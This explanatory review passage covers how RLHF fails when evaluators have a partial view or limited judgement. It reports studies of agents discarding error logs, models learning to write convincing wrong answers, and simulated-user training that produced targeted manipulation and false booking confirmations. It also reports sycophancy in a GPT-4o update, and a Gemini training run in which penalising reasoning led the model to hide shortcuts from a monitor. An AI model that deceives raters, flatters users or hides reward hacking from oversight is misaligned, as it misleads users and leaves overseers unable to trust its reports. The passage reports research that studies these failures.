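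Training never leads the agent to choose the quiet installation, because success leaves the same log as stopping after Python, while failure shows an error. Stopping gets the same credit as a successful quiet installation, without the risk of a visible error. If evaluators think there is more than a 30 percent chance that a silent log means success, the agent stops and gets credit for work it didn't do. Below 30 percent, it produces the long report. Lang and colleagues' simulations matched this prediction in all but four settings of the penalty and the evaluator's trust.

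These examples leave out an obvious way for an agent to mislead an evaluator, which is to misreport its own results. An agent that manages somebody's savings, for example, could assure them that the savings are growing when they are not. Lang and colleagues set aside agents that report directly on their results by assuming that what the evaluator sees depends only on the state of the environment. Experiments have since tested whether language models trained on human ratings learn to give misleading answers.

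### Rewards that no comparison can tell apart

So far the training program has been built on the wrong assumption that the evaluator sees everything. Lang and colleagues next suppose that the program is given the evaluator's exact belief and takes it into account. Even then, unlimited comparisons may not be enough to find the best policy when the evaluator has only a partial view. With a full view, they would determine the return up to an added constant, which is enough to find it.

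A log that shows a successful CUDA installation looks the same whether or not the agent gave the command to discard errors. If the evaluator thinks the two cases are equally likely, the comparisons reveal only their average value, which is 10. Both kinds of success could be worth 10, as they really are. But success with errors discarded could also be worth 20, while success without discarding them could be worth 0. The evaluator would make the same choices under either reward function, so no amount of data could rule out the second. An agent trained on the second reward function would learn to discard its error messages.

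The general result has the same form. Two return functions lead to the same choices if, apart from a constant, their difference meets two conditions. It must average to zero under the evaluator's belief for everything the evaluator might see, and it must be the total of some reward assigned to individual states. In Lang and colleagues' notation, such differences form the set

$$\ker\mathbf{B}\cap\operatorname{im}\mathbf{\Gamma},$$

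where $\mathbf B$ is the table of the evaluator's beliefs and $\mathbf\Gamma$ adds up rewards over a trajectory. They call this set the *ambiguity*.

The second condition sometimes removes the ambiguity. In the NumPy example, a silent log can mean that the agent stopped or that a quiet installation succeeded, so the evaluator's choices again reveal only an average of the two outcomes' values. Here, though, the other logs are unambiguous, and the program can use them to work out the value of stopping after Python. It can then calculate the value of a quiet success from that value and the average.

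Lang and colleagues tested this approach in four settings, all with a penalty of 1. Training that accounted for the evaluator's belief found the best policy in three of them, while ordinary training found it in none.

| Task and chance of success | Evaluator's belief about a silent log | Ordinary training | Training that models the belief | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | Hidden failure, 50% | Hides errors | Hides errors | Normal log |
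| CUDA, 10% | Hidden failure, 90% | Normal log | Stops | Stop |
| NumPy, 50% | Quiet success, 90% | Stops | Quiet installation | Quiet installation |
| NumPy, 50% | Quiet success, 10% | Long report | Quiet installation | Quiet installation |

The theory leads us to expect the failure in the first row, because the CUDA task leaves the reward ambiguous. The reward is just as ambiguous in the second row, and Lang and colleagues attribute that success to luck. So only the two NumPy results support the method, and in those cases the theory already guarantees that the correct return can be recovered. The test was also very easy, because the evaluator was simulated, the program received the exact probability of each choice instead of individual choices, and there were only 28 pairs of trajectories to compare.

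Modelling the evaluator's belief can even produce worse policies than ordinary training. Lang and colleagues construct a case in which this happens with some of the returns that fit the evaluator's choices. A program that recognises that several returns fit still has to choose among them, and the paper leaves open how it could do so safely.

### Crediting the behaviour the evaluator thought they saw

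A follow-up paper, *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025), starts from the idea that if an evaluator approves of the hovering hand believing it has grasped the ball, the approval is evidence that grasping is good. A training program that accounted for the mistake could credit the approval to grasping, so the evaluator's error would no longer reward hovering.

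Nobody forms a probability for every possible sequence of events, as the 2024 model assumes. Lang and Forré suppose instead that people judge behaviour by a limited number of features, such as whether a piece of code is valid or contains a security vulnerability. Each trajectory $\xi$ has true feature strengths $\lambda(\xi)$, and an evaluator who sees $o$ believes in strengths $\epsilon(o)$. If the vector $R$ gives the value of each feature, then

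$$G(\xi)=\langle\lambda(\xi),R\rangle,\qquad \bar G(o)=\langle\epsilon(o),R\rangle,$$

where the brackets mean multiplying each feature's strength by its value and adding up the results. The program learns $R$ from the feedback and the believed features, then applies it to the true ones.

This version also covers evaluators who see everything but don't understand it. In one of Lang and Forré's examples, people rate code and fail to notice a vulnerability. Suppose valid code earns 2 points and a vulnerability subtracts 5. If two valid pieces of code each have a vulnerability, the evaluator gives −3 to the one whose vulnerability they notice and 2 to the other.

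An ordinary program that can detect both vulnerabilities receives two pieces of code with the same features but very different scores. If other examples have established that validity is worth 2 points, the best compromise is to subtract 2.5 points for a vulnerability, half the correct penalty. A program with information about which vulnerability the evaluator missed can learn the full penalty of 5 points from the first piece and correct the score of the second to −3.

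The method fails if the evaluator never notices any vulnerabilities. The feedback then contains no information about how bad vulnerabilities are, and even a reward function that encourages the agent to create them fits the data. Evaluators don't have to notice every problem, as long as the features they believe they see, across all the examples, can be combined to give the true features of any trajectory. In particular, they must at least sometimes notice every kind of problem that can occur.

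Prior knowledge can make up for some of what evaluators can't see. Lang and Forré show this with a small version of the robot hand example, in which a hand should press a button on a grid of four cells. The evaluator sees the grid only from below, so cannot tell some mirror-image positions apart. A reward of 1 for pressing in one of these positions and −1 for pressing in its mirror image would have no effect on the evaluator's feedback. If the program assumes that mirror images and rotations of a scene are worth the same, and that only pressing can earn a reward, the feedback determines the return completely.

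### Can anyone know what evaluators believe?

An obvious objection is that a program cannot look up an evaluator's beliefs or infer them from the evaluator's choices. In the CUDA example, suspicion and the penalty for hiding affect those choices only through the product $p_H(5+r)$. An evaluator who is 50 percent suspicious and subtracts 1 point for hiding would make the same choices as one who is 30 percent suspicious and subtracts 5, or one who is 60 percent suspicious and subtracts nothing. Lang and colleagues cite a more general result by Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), that one cannot learn both a person's values and how that person makes decisions from the same behaviour without further assumptions.

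Beliefs also differ between evaluators and probably change during training. An evaluator who discovers one hidden error is likely to interpret the next log without error messages differently. A table of beliefs that was accurate at the start could soon be out of date.

Lang and colleagues prove that, if there is no ambiguity, a sufficiently small error in the assumed beliefs causes a proportionally small error in the learned return. But the constant of proportionality can be large when different returns lead to almost the same choices.

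Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, study a related case in which the learner has the restricted view. For example, a chatbot sees a user's words but has to infer the user's goals. They show that part of the error in the learned reward shrinks as comparisons accumulate, while another part comes from the learner's mistaken beliefs and is not removed by more comparisons. Under their conditions, mistaken beliefs do not build up indefinitely over a long interaction, because the hidden state changes randomly enough that its past, and old errors about it, matter less and less. These results do not directly cover evaluators' beliefs, but they suggest that more labels would not make up for a wrong model of those beliefs.

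Lang and Forré agree that nobody can realistically specify an evaluator's beliefs exactly. They prove that a more general model of those beliefs is enough, as long as it can represent everything the true model can and leaves no ambiguity. They suggest building it from a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data. The foundation model would receive the full record of what the agent did, and its internal activity would serve as the true features. A second version, meant to share the evaluator's blind spots, would supply the believed features.

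They make three proposals for the second version. If the evaluator lacks information, the first is to show the same model only what the evaluator saw. If the evaluator misunderstands what is in plain view, the other two are to instruct the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or to use a copy from earlier in its training, when it was less capable.

The first proposal is close to ordinary RLHF. For the robot hand, developers could fit the reward model to the evaluators' choices using only the video the evaluators watched, then have it score new behaviour from several camera angles. If the model had learned that people prefer grasping, a side view might let it detect an empty hand that it would miss, as the evaluators did, from their camera alone.

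The other two proposals are much more speculative. Lang and Forré point to evidence that a language model's internal activity can indicate whether a statement is true even when the model's answer is false. A model told to imitate a mistaken evaluator might therefore give the evaluator's answers while representing the truth internally. The program would then treat the truth as something the evaluator had believed. The copy from earlier in training might have different blind spots from a person's. Lang and Forré ran no experiments on any of these ideas.

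Improving what the evaluator sees may often be easier, as the OpenAI team did by adding white lines. Lang and colleagues hope their work will encourage developers to make sure evaluators observe the full state of the environment. Where that would cost too much, they suggest combining a few expensive judgements based on the full state with many cheap ones based on a partial view. Other researchers have tried delaying feedback until evaluators know the outcome.

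## Do language models learn to mislead the people who rate them?

A language model can mislead an evaluator by giving a wrong answer that reads well. According to the theory of evaluators with a partial view, training will favour such answers if they win more approval than honest ones, but only experiments with people can show how often that happens. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), which reports the best-known experiment, found that people misjudged a model's answers more often after RLHF than before it. Other researchers later found faults in the training set-up that probably account for a good part of the effect.

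### An experiment with known answers

Wen and colleagues chose two tasks in which they could check every judgement against a correct answer. The first uses QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The model chooses between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, then writes an argument for its choice. Three to five people with no time limit had settled which answer was right. In the second task, the model writes a Python program to solve a problem from a collection called APPS. The program counts as correct if it passes all of the problem's unit tests (34 on average), each of which runs it on one input and checks the output.

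The researchers used models with 7 billion parameters, Llama 2 for the questions and DeepSeek-Coder for the programs. They trained two versions of Llama 2, one with a task-specific reward model and one with a general reward model. They trained the task-specific reward model on people's verdicts on arguments about QuALITY questions, and the general one on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two models.

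For programming, the researchers had too few human judgements to fit a reward model, so they wrote a simple substitute. In a pilot study, people had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests of their own, so the reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests for its problem and 0 otherwise. This reward correlated at 0.59 with people's verdicts, almost as high as the 0.63 between one person's verdicts and another's. Full correctness correlated at only 0.49 with people's verdicts.

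Real people then judged answers from the models before and after training, on 250 questions for each task, without knowing which model had produced each one. For the reading questions, Wen and colleagues hired 35 experienced readers, including teachers, writers and editors. They had the passage and three minutes to decide, which is enough time to read about a fifth of it at an ordinary speed. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

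Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings, but approval rose in all of them.

| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| False positive rate, before and after | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

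The error rate is the share of all outputs that evaluators misjudged. The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that they approved, counted only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong. Evaluators misjudged more than half the outputs of the model trained on the task-specific reward, which is worse than chance. If about half of that model's answers were right, evaluators must have approved a larger share of its wrong answers than of its right ones.

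Between 71 and 90 percent of evaluators, depending on the setting, made more errors with the trained model, so the change was not caused by a few gullible individuals. Evaluators also put in at least as much effort with the trained model. The readers used their full three minutes with both models, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. The programming result is statistically the weakest, with a p-value of 0.049 and only ten evaluators.

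Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness, and people judged the models' outputs on 160 of the questions. Correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose much less than with the other rewards. So the rise in false positives seems to come from the flawed rewards rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

### What made the wrong answers convincing

Before RLHF, the question-answering model's arguments often had obvious flaws. In one example, it began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. The model invented evidence both before and after RLHF, but the earlier inventions were sometimes irrelevant or made no sense. After RLHF, it argued consistently for its choice and supported it with plausible statistics or selected passages from the text. One evaluator agreed with a wrong answer because of statistics the model had made up.

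The trained programming model wrote code with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. Evaluators who could not follow the code had to rely on a few tests of their own, which wrong programs often passed. In one case, the trained model's program passed 26.8 percent of the official tests, and the evaluators who judged it approved it. The untrained model's program passed 58.3 percent, but it was clearly laid out, and its evaluators caught the mistake.

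This is less surprising given that training had rewarded the model for passing two easy tests, and evaluators then checked its programs with a handful of easy tests. The researchers had designed the reward to resemble what evaluators do, so the model did not need to learn anything about people to do well. The experiment does show that the skill carried over to tests the model had never encountered.

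Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the wrong programs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. A similar probe had worked almost perfectly on a model that researchers had trained to write flawed code when given a trigger. On the RLHF model, the probe did little better than guessing. It may have failed because the model did not represent its errors as errors.

### A reward model that never saw the story

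In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) ran the original paper's published code for the reading questions with the general reward. As in the original, the learned reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. But their trained models each gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98 percent of the time. The published starting model already chose B 88.5 percent of the time.

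Chandna and colleagues traced this to two faults. The training program cut each story off after a few hundred tokens, though Llama 2 accepts 4,096. They used GPT-4o to check whether the remaining text was enough to determine the answer, and for 86 to 88 percent of the examples it was not. A policy that answered every answerable question correctly and guessed the rest would therefore be right only about 57 percent of the time, so training could hardly improve accuracy.

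The second fault was that neither reward model received the story during training. They received only the question, the two answers and the model's argument, so they couldn't check a quotation or tell a true claim from an invented one. They could only score an argument by how much it sounded like those that people had approved of. Since the policy usually couldn't know the answer either, writing more persuasively was almost the only way for it to get a higher score.

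Chandna and colleagues write that the original paper mentions neither fault. A table in its appendix omits the story from the reward models' inputs, but it also omits the story from the inputs of the policy, which received part of it. Readers could therefore hardly have told from the table that the reward models weren't given the story.

To test the effect of the faults, Chandna and colleagues switched to Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model. They also had the policy argue before choosing its answer. Accuracy then rose with the learned reward, from 49 to 72 percent. In another run, they kept Llama 3.1 but restored both faults.

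| Model | Access to the story | Accuracy | Did accuracy fall as the learned reward rose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Cut short for the policy, absent for the reward model | from about 52% to about 50% | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 | Cut short for the policy, absent for the reward model | little better than chance | No |
| Llama 3.1 | Full for both | from 49% to 72% | No |

The middle row shows that reward hacking, as Chandna and colleagues define it here, had already disappeared before they restored the story, so the change of model or the new answer format must have contributed. They did not test those two changes separately. They could not have tested Llama 2 with full stories, because the average passage is longer than the model's context window.

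The definition they used is also rather strict for this purpose because it requires accuracy to fall, and a model that is close to guessing on two-way questions has little room to get worse. Wen and colleagues' complaint was that approval rises without a matching rise in correctness. In the middle row, the learned reward still rose while accuracy hardly improved, which looks more like the original result than the word "No" suggests. The clearest finding is the difference between the last two rows. Training made the answers much more accurate when the policy could read the story and the reward model could check the answers against it.

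### How much of the result survives?

Jiaxin Wen, first author of the original paper, told Chandna and colleagues that the human judges in earlier work could not read the full story either. Chandna and colleagues replied that those judges had other aids, which the reward models lacked. The original team also defended the set-up as realistic, because people with limited time cannot check every answer against a long text and many companies cannot afford to train models on long texts.

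The first part of that defence is somewhat persuasive. An evaluator with three minutes for a 5,000-token passage is somewhat like a reward model that isn't given the story. But cutting the policy's own text short prevents the model from finding the right answer, however good the evaluator is. A developer who noticed the problem would fix it, which would probably improve the model.

In their re-examination, Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings, because each run needed eight large graphics processors for about three days. They did no new study with people. After the repairs, 28 percent of the answers were still wrong. A model's wrong answers can become more persuasive even as it becomes more accurate, but nobody has measured whether evaluators would find these wrong answers more convincing than those of an untrained model.

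They did not retrain the programming model either. They found that the training program cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited solutions to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense code that evaluators struggled to read. Still, they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect in programming.

It therefore still holds that evaluators approved more wrong outputs from the trained models, even though they were paid to be accurate and could see the passage or the code. But the claim that standard RLHF causes this is now much weaker, at least for the reading questions. On those questions, the experiment shows what happens when a model cannot do its task and its reward cannot check the answer. Developers normally try to avoid that situation, but they may fail when tasks are too hard for both the model and its raters.

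### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Chandna and colleagues accept that training a model on people's approval gives it an incentive to mislead them. They say that this has already happened in products, but through feedback from users rather than paid evaluators. Evaluators follow instructions and developers can check their work, whereas users press a button if they like an answer, often one about their own plans, opinions or feelings. A model trained on such ratings can become *sycophantic*, flattering users or agreeing with them at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

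On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Three days later it began to withdraw the update. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model was noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward, which had limited sycophancy.

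For example, suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point lower than a frank one on the main reward, but 2 points higher on each of two new rewards. If the developers add one new reward with 20 percent of the total weight, flattery gains 0.4 points and loses 0.8, so training favours the frank answer. If they add both at 20 percent each, the main reward keeps only 60 percent of the weight. Flattery then gains 0.8 points and loses 0.6, so training favours the flattering answer, a problem that testing each new reward separately would miss.

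OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

The trial could hardly have revealed the fault, because it relied on much the same kind of evidence as the new reward. If users like flattery, a flattering model will do well both in training and in a test of whether users like the model. The testers noticed something because they were judging the model's behaviour itself rather than answers to their own questions.

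In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time. Someone who rates a reply straight away doesn't yet know whether the advice was good. This case is stronger evidence than a laboratory experiment in that it involved real users of a widely used product. But it is uncertain how much the user ratings contributed to the sycophancy, because OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment and gives no results from retraining the model without them.

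### Training on simulated users

Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues isolated this effect in 2024, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. (Carroll also helped re-examine Wen's experiment.) They used reinforcement learning to train language models to win the approval of simulated users, in settings such as therapy-like conversations and help with bookings. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users when that earned better ratings. For example, a booking assistant learned to tell users a booking had gone through when it had failed.

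Even when only 2 percent of the simulated users responded well to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving properly with everybody else. For example, if manipulation raised approval by 40 percentage points among the vulnerable 2 percent and lowered it by 40 points among the rest, manipulating everyone would reduce average approval by about 38 points. Manipulating only the vulnerable users would raise it by 0.8 points, so training favours targeting them. A developer who looked at average ratings or read a random sample of conversations would probably miss this.

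Williams and colleagues tried mixing ordinary safety training into the process and using another language model to filter out harmful conversations before the policy learned from them. Both remedies helped in some settings but backfired in others, sometimes leading to subtler manipulation.

The researchers decided how the simulated users would react, so we cannot infer from these results how many real users reward manipulation. But the results do show that a model can find and exploit a small group of users without being instructed to.

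### How common is sycophancy?

Several groups have measured sycophancy, which is easier to measure than manipulation. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Myra Cheng and colleagues, October 2025) found that 11 language models endorsed users' actions 50 percent more often than people did, including when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In experiments with 1,604 participants, those who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated its answers as better and were more willing to use it again. If developers train models on such ratings, they will reward sycophancy despite the harm it does.

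*SycEval*, published by Aaron Fanous and colleagues earlier in 2025, tested whether three leading models would change their answers to mathematical and medical questions when a user objected. They did so in 58 percent of cases. In 44 percent of cases a model replaced a wrong answer with the right one, and in about 15 percent it replaced a right answer with a wrong one, so the 58 percent figure overstates the problem.

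Neither study shows where the behaviour comes from. To find its source, Mrinank Sharma, Meg Tong and colleagues analysed about 15,000 human comparisons of the kind used to train reward models in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). Whether an answer matched the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. Paid evaluators can therefore teach a model to be sycophantic too, though the preference for agreement in these data was moderate.

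Sharma and colleagues then tested a reward model used in training Anthropic's assistant Claude 2. They gave it a user's misconception with two possible replies, one that endorsed the mistake and one that briefly corrected it. The reward model scored the endorsement higher 95 percent of the time. It did better when the correction also explained the mistake, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the endorsement higher in nearly half the cases.

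People sometimes preferred the sycophantic replies too. But Wen and colleagues point out that the replies in that part of the study came from a model explicitly told to deceive, so they may have been more persuasive than those a model learns to write through ordinary training. Sycophancy also has causes other than RLHF, since Sharma and colleagues found some of it in the model before reinforcement learning began. Further training increased some forms of it but not others.

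### A penalty on written reasoning

Misleading behaviour can also arise when the judge is a program. Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers monitor this text for signs of shortcuts, such as exploiting a flaw in a test instead of solving the problem. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run, with no human evaluator, in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well.

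Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes how the model's reasoning discussed shortcuts much less openly as training went on. Hacking-related wording became 61 percent less frequent, but features of the model's solutions that are associated with shortcuts became 26 percent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. If the number of shortcuts rose in proportion to the associated solution features, the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled.

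Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have concluded that the problem was shrinking. The robot hand of 2017 exploited a similar gap between what the camera showed and what the hand did. In Google's case, the penalty created the gap, because the model could avoid being penalised just by leaving out the incriminating words.

A second, comparable run supports this explanation. In that run, the penalty no longer took the model's reasoning into account, and the amount of hacking-related wording stayed roughly constant. The first run was small and did not contribute to any released model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. Dragan and Popa cite the case as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Anthropic also accidentally exposed the reasoning of its model Claude Mythos Preview to the training signal in about 8 percent of training episodes,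 according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*.

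## How reliable are human evaluators?

Evaluators also misjudge behaviour that hasn't been shaped by training to fool them. Researchers can measure this in video games and simulated robotics by training one agent on people's comparisons and another on comparisons from a program that reads the true score. Apart from chance, any difference between the two agents is due to the people's judgements.

### People against a program that knows the score

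On most of the Atari games in the 2017 experiments, agents trained on human comparisons did as well as, or slightly worse than, agents trained on the same number of simulated comparisons. Often they only matched agents trained on 40 percent fewer, which would make 5,500 human comparisons worth about 3,300 simulated ones. On most of the robot tasks, a human comparison was worth between half a simulated one and a whole one. Christiano and colleagues suggest three reasons for the gap in the games: people made mistakes, contractors working on the same run were inconsistent with one another, and they worked at uneven rates, so that too many comparisons covered the same narrow range of play. The third reason is a problem with scheduling rather than with the evaluators' judgement.

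As described earlier, people did badly on Qbert but beat the program on Enduro, where they rewarded progress towards overtaking. They also beat it on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, where the researchers had instructed them to prefer a robot that was standing upright and to use speed only as a tiebreaker. The programmed reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it helped less. Some of the credit for the Ant result therefore belongs to the researchers.

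Ibarz and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2018 with agents that had first imitated an expert. This time, human comparisons produced better agents than the program's only in BeamRider. Results were similar in most games, but in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong the human comparisons led to clearly worse agents. The contractors mislabelled 5 to 10 percent of pairs, which matters in Montezuma's Revenge but little in most other games. The other problem was that they rewarded something other than the score.

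### Rewarding steps towards the goal

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores a temple full of deadly traps. The game does not deduct points for dying, but the evaluators marked down clips in which the agent died, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, the evaluators cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points. The agent could then get more reward by missing the ball, because the restart gave it an easy hit.

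These judgements were reasonable. "Stay alive" and "keep your eye on the ball" are good advice for a beginner, and a 1.7-second clip often shows a hit but not whether it led to a point. The 2017 instructions for Breakout listed hitting the ball first among the signs of good play. The advice does harm only because training turns it into a reward that the agent can collect repeatedly.

In games that require a lot of exploration, evaluators preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. These preferences created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", which trapped the agent in repetitive and fruitless behaviour. The researchers had thought people might be most useful in these games, since they could encourage the agent to head somewhere promising.

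For example, suppose evaluators like clips of the agent walking towards a door, and the reward model learns to give 1 point for each step towards it and nothing for a step away. If the door is ten steps off, walking there earns 10 points, but stepping forwards and back earns a point every two steps for as long as the game lasts. The agent would gain nothing from this if each step back lost it a point, as under the potential-based shaping described earlier. For the reward model to learn that penalty, evaluators would have to dislike each step back exactly as much as they liked each step forwards, which they were not asked to do.

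### Praise for improvement

*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) found that people's feedback on an action depends on how the agent usually behaves. Ibarz and colleagues cite the study for a broader claim, that people are bad at shaping rewards.

They recruited people online to train a virtual dog, which had to reach a yellow square quickly without walking over green ones. After each step, the trainer moved a slider between −50, for scolding and a mild electric shock, and +50, for praise and treats. The dog followed a script regardless of the feedback. On its third attempt, it always took a detour that avoided the green squares, which the researchers classed as "alright" behaviour. Only the dog's first two attempts differed between groups. The table shows the feedback for the first step of the third attempt.

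| Behaviour on the first two attempts | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Bad (walked over the green squares) | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright (took the detour) | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good (took the shortest safe path) | −10.8 | −18 |

On average, trainers who had seen a dog behave badly praised the same step that the other two groups scolded. Individual ratings varied a lot, with standard deviations of more than 20 points, but the difference between the first group and the other two was statistically clear.

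MacGlashan and colleagues model this kind of feedback with the *advantage* of an action,

$$A^\pi(s,a)=Q^\pi(s,a)-V^\pi(s),$$

where $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the total reward to expect after taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and then following the policy $\pi$, and $V^\pi(s)$ is the total to expect from following the policy throughout. Suppose three actions lead to totals of 1, 5 and 9. For an agent that always takes the worst, the middle action has an advantage of +4. Once the agent has learned to take the best, the advantage of the same action is −4. The best action's own advantage falls from +8 to 0 as the agent masters it, so a trainer who gives feedback in this way gradually stops praising good behaviour.

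A program that treats feedback as a fixed verdict on an action can go wrong when a trainer's praise tapers off. MacGlashan and colleagues report that a robot trained with TAMER, which learns from a trainer's approval or disapproval, could unlearn a behaviour when this happened. Their own algorithm treats feedback as an advantage, meaning how much better or worse an action is than the learner's current behaviour, and they used it to teach a wheeled robot five behaviours. They note that animal trainers learn to taper their praise deliberately. They conclude that the trainers were giving useful information which existing programs interpreted wrongly, a view more favourable to human evaluators than that of Ibarz and colleagues.

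Comparisons avoid much of the problem of changing expectations. An evaluator who expects a lot from the agent will judge both clips more harshly by about the same amount, and will still prefer the better one. Expectations are more likely to affect ratings of single items, such as the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. A user who is used to good answers may well give a thumbs-down to one they would have praised a year earlier.

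### Measuring agreement

A chatbot's answer has no game score to check people's judgements against, so researchers usually measure how far evaluators agree with one another. *Raw agreement* is the share of items on which two evaluators give the same answer. But two people who pick at random will also agree some of the time. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the raw agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement to expect if both gave each answer as often as they do now, but at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The table shows two made-up cases in which a pair of evaluators judges 100 items.

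| | Which answer is better, A or B? | Is this answer safe? |
|---|---|---|
| Both give the first reply (A, or "safe") | 40 | 79 |
| Both give the second reply (B, or "unsafe") | 40 | 1 |
| They differ (10 each way) | 20 | 20 |
| Raw agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 80.4% |
| Kappa | 0.60 | −0.02 |

In the right-hand column, each evaluator calls 89 of the 100 answers safe, so random replies at that rate would agree on $0.89^2+0.11^2=80.4$ percent of answers. The raw agreement of 80 percent doesn't show that the evaluators call 21 answers unsafe between them but agree on only one of those.

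Kappa can also make good agreement look bad, so it is best read alongside raw agreement. *PairPref* (2026), a test of when a chatbot should use what it remembers about a user, had two annotators check 200 pairs of situations. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199. Their raw agreement was 99.5 percent, but their kappa was 0 because kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance, which was also 99.5 percent.

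For comparisons in which each side wins about half the time, chance agreement is 50 percent, and the formula reduces to $\kappa=2p_o-1$.

### How often do people agree about answers?

Stiennon, Ouyang, Bai and their colleagues reported agreement of 63 to 77 percent in the 2020 to 2022 papers that established RLHF for language models, according to Casper and colleagues. Some of these figures measure agreement between annotators, and others measure agreement between annotators and researchers. If chance agreement is 50 percent, they correspond to kappas of roughly 0.26 to 0.54.

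Newer figures are not much higher. In *TaP* (2025), a framework for generating preference data, human annotators agreed on nearly 80 percent of 300 pairs. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of AI-written research reports. Two experts agreed 71.4 percent of the time, for a kappa of 0.43. All three agreed on 57.8 percent of pairs, compared with 25 percent expected from coin flips. Kappa was highest on law and regulation (0.50) and lowest on the arts (0.35).

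The paper calls 71.4 percent a practical upper bound for any model trained on these labels, but this does not follow. If each pair has a right answer, and each expert independently finds it with probability $q$, two experts agree with probability

$$q^2+(1-q)^2.$$

Setting this agreement rate to 0.714 gives each expert an accuracy of $q\approx 0.83$. A model that was always right would therefore match a single expert 83 percent of the time and the majority of three about 92 percent of the time. Two fallible people agree with each other less often than either of them is right, because a mistake by only one of them makes them disagree.

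The calculation assumes that evaluators make mistakes independently. A mistake they share raises their agreement while lowering their accuracy. The people who watched the robot hand hover in front of its object could have agreed perfectly and still been wrong. The language models in *TaP* agreed with one another on more than 90 percent of pairs, but they may have learned the same errors from similar training data, or they may be better judges than people.

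People don't always agree with themselves either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot answers and judged them again three days later. They preferred the same answer both times in 68 percent of 75 comparisons. The figure was 73.9 percent when they had first called one answer "much better" and 58.6 percent when they had called it "slightly better". With so few comparisons, the overall figure could be off by about 10 points either way, and the difference between strong and weak preferences could be chance. A switch to "about the same" also counted as a change. Still, these people were no more consistent with themselves than evaluators in the other studies were with one another, so a good part of the disagreement between people may not come from different views.

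### When there is no preference to report

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that developers work hard on combining people's answers without first asking whether those answers express preferences. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people will answer questions on which they have no opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues sort inconsistent answers into four groups by cause: the person has no preference; the person makes one up on the spot, depending on what comes to mind; the measurement fails, for instance because the person misread the task; or the person has a genuine preference that has not quite settled.

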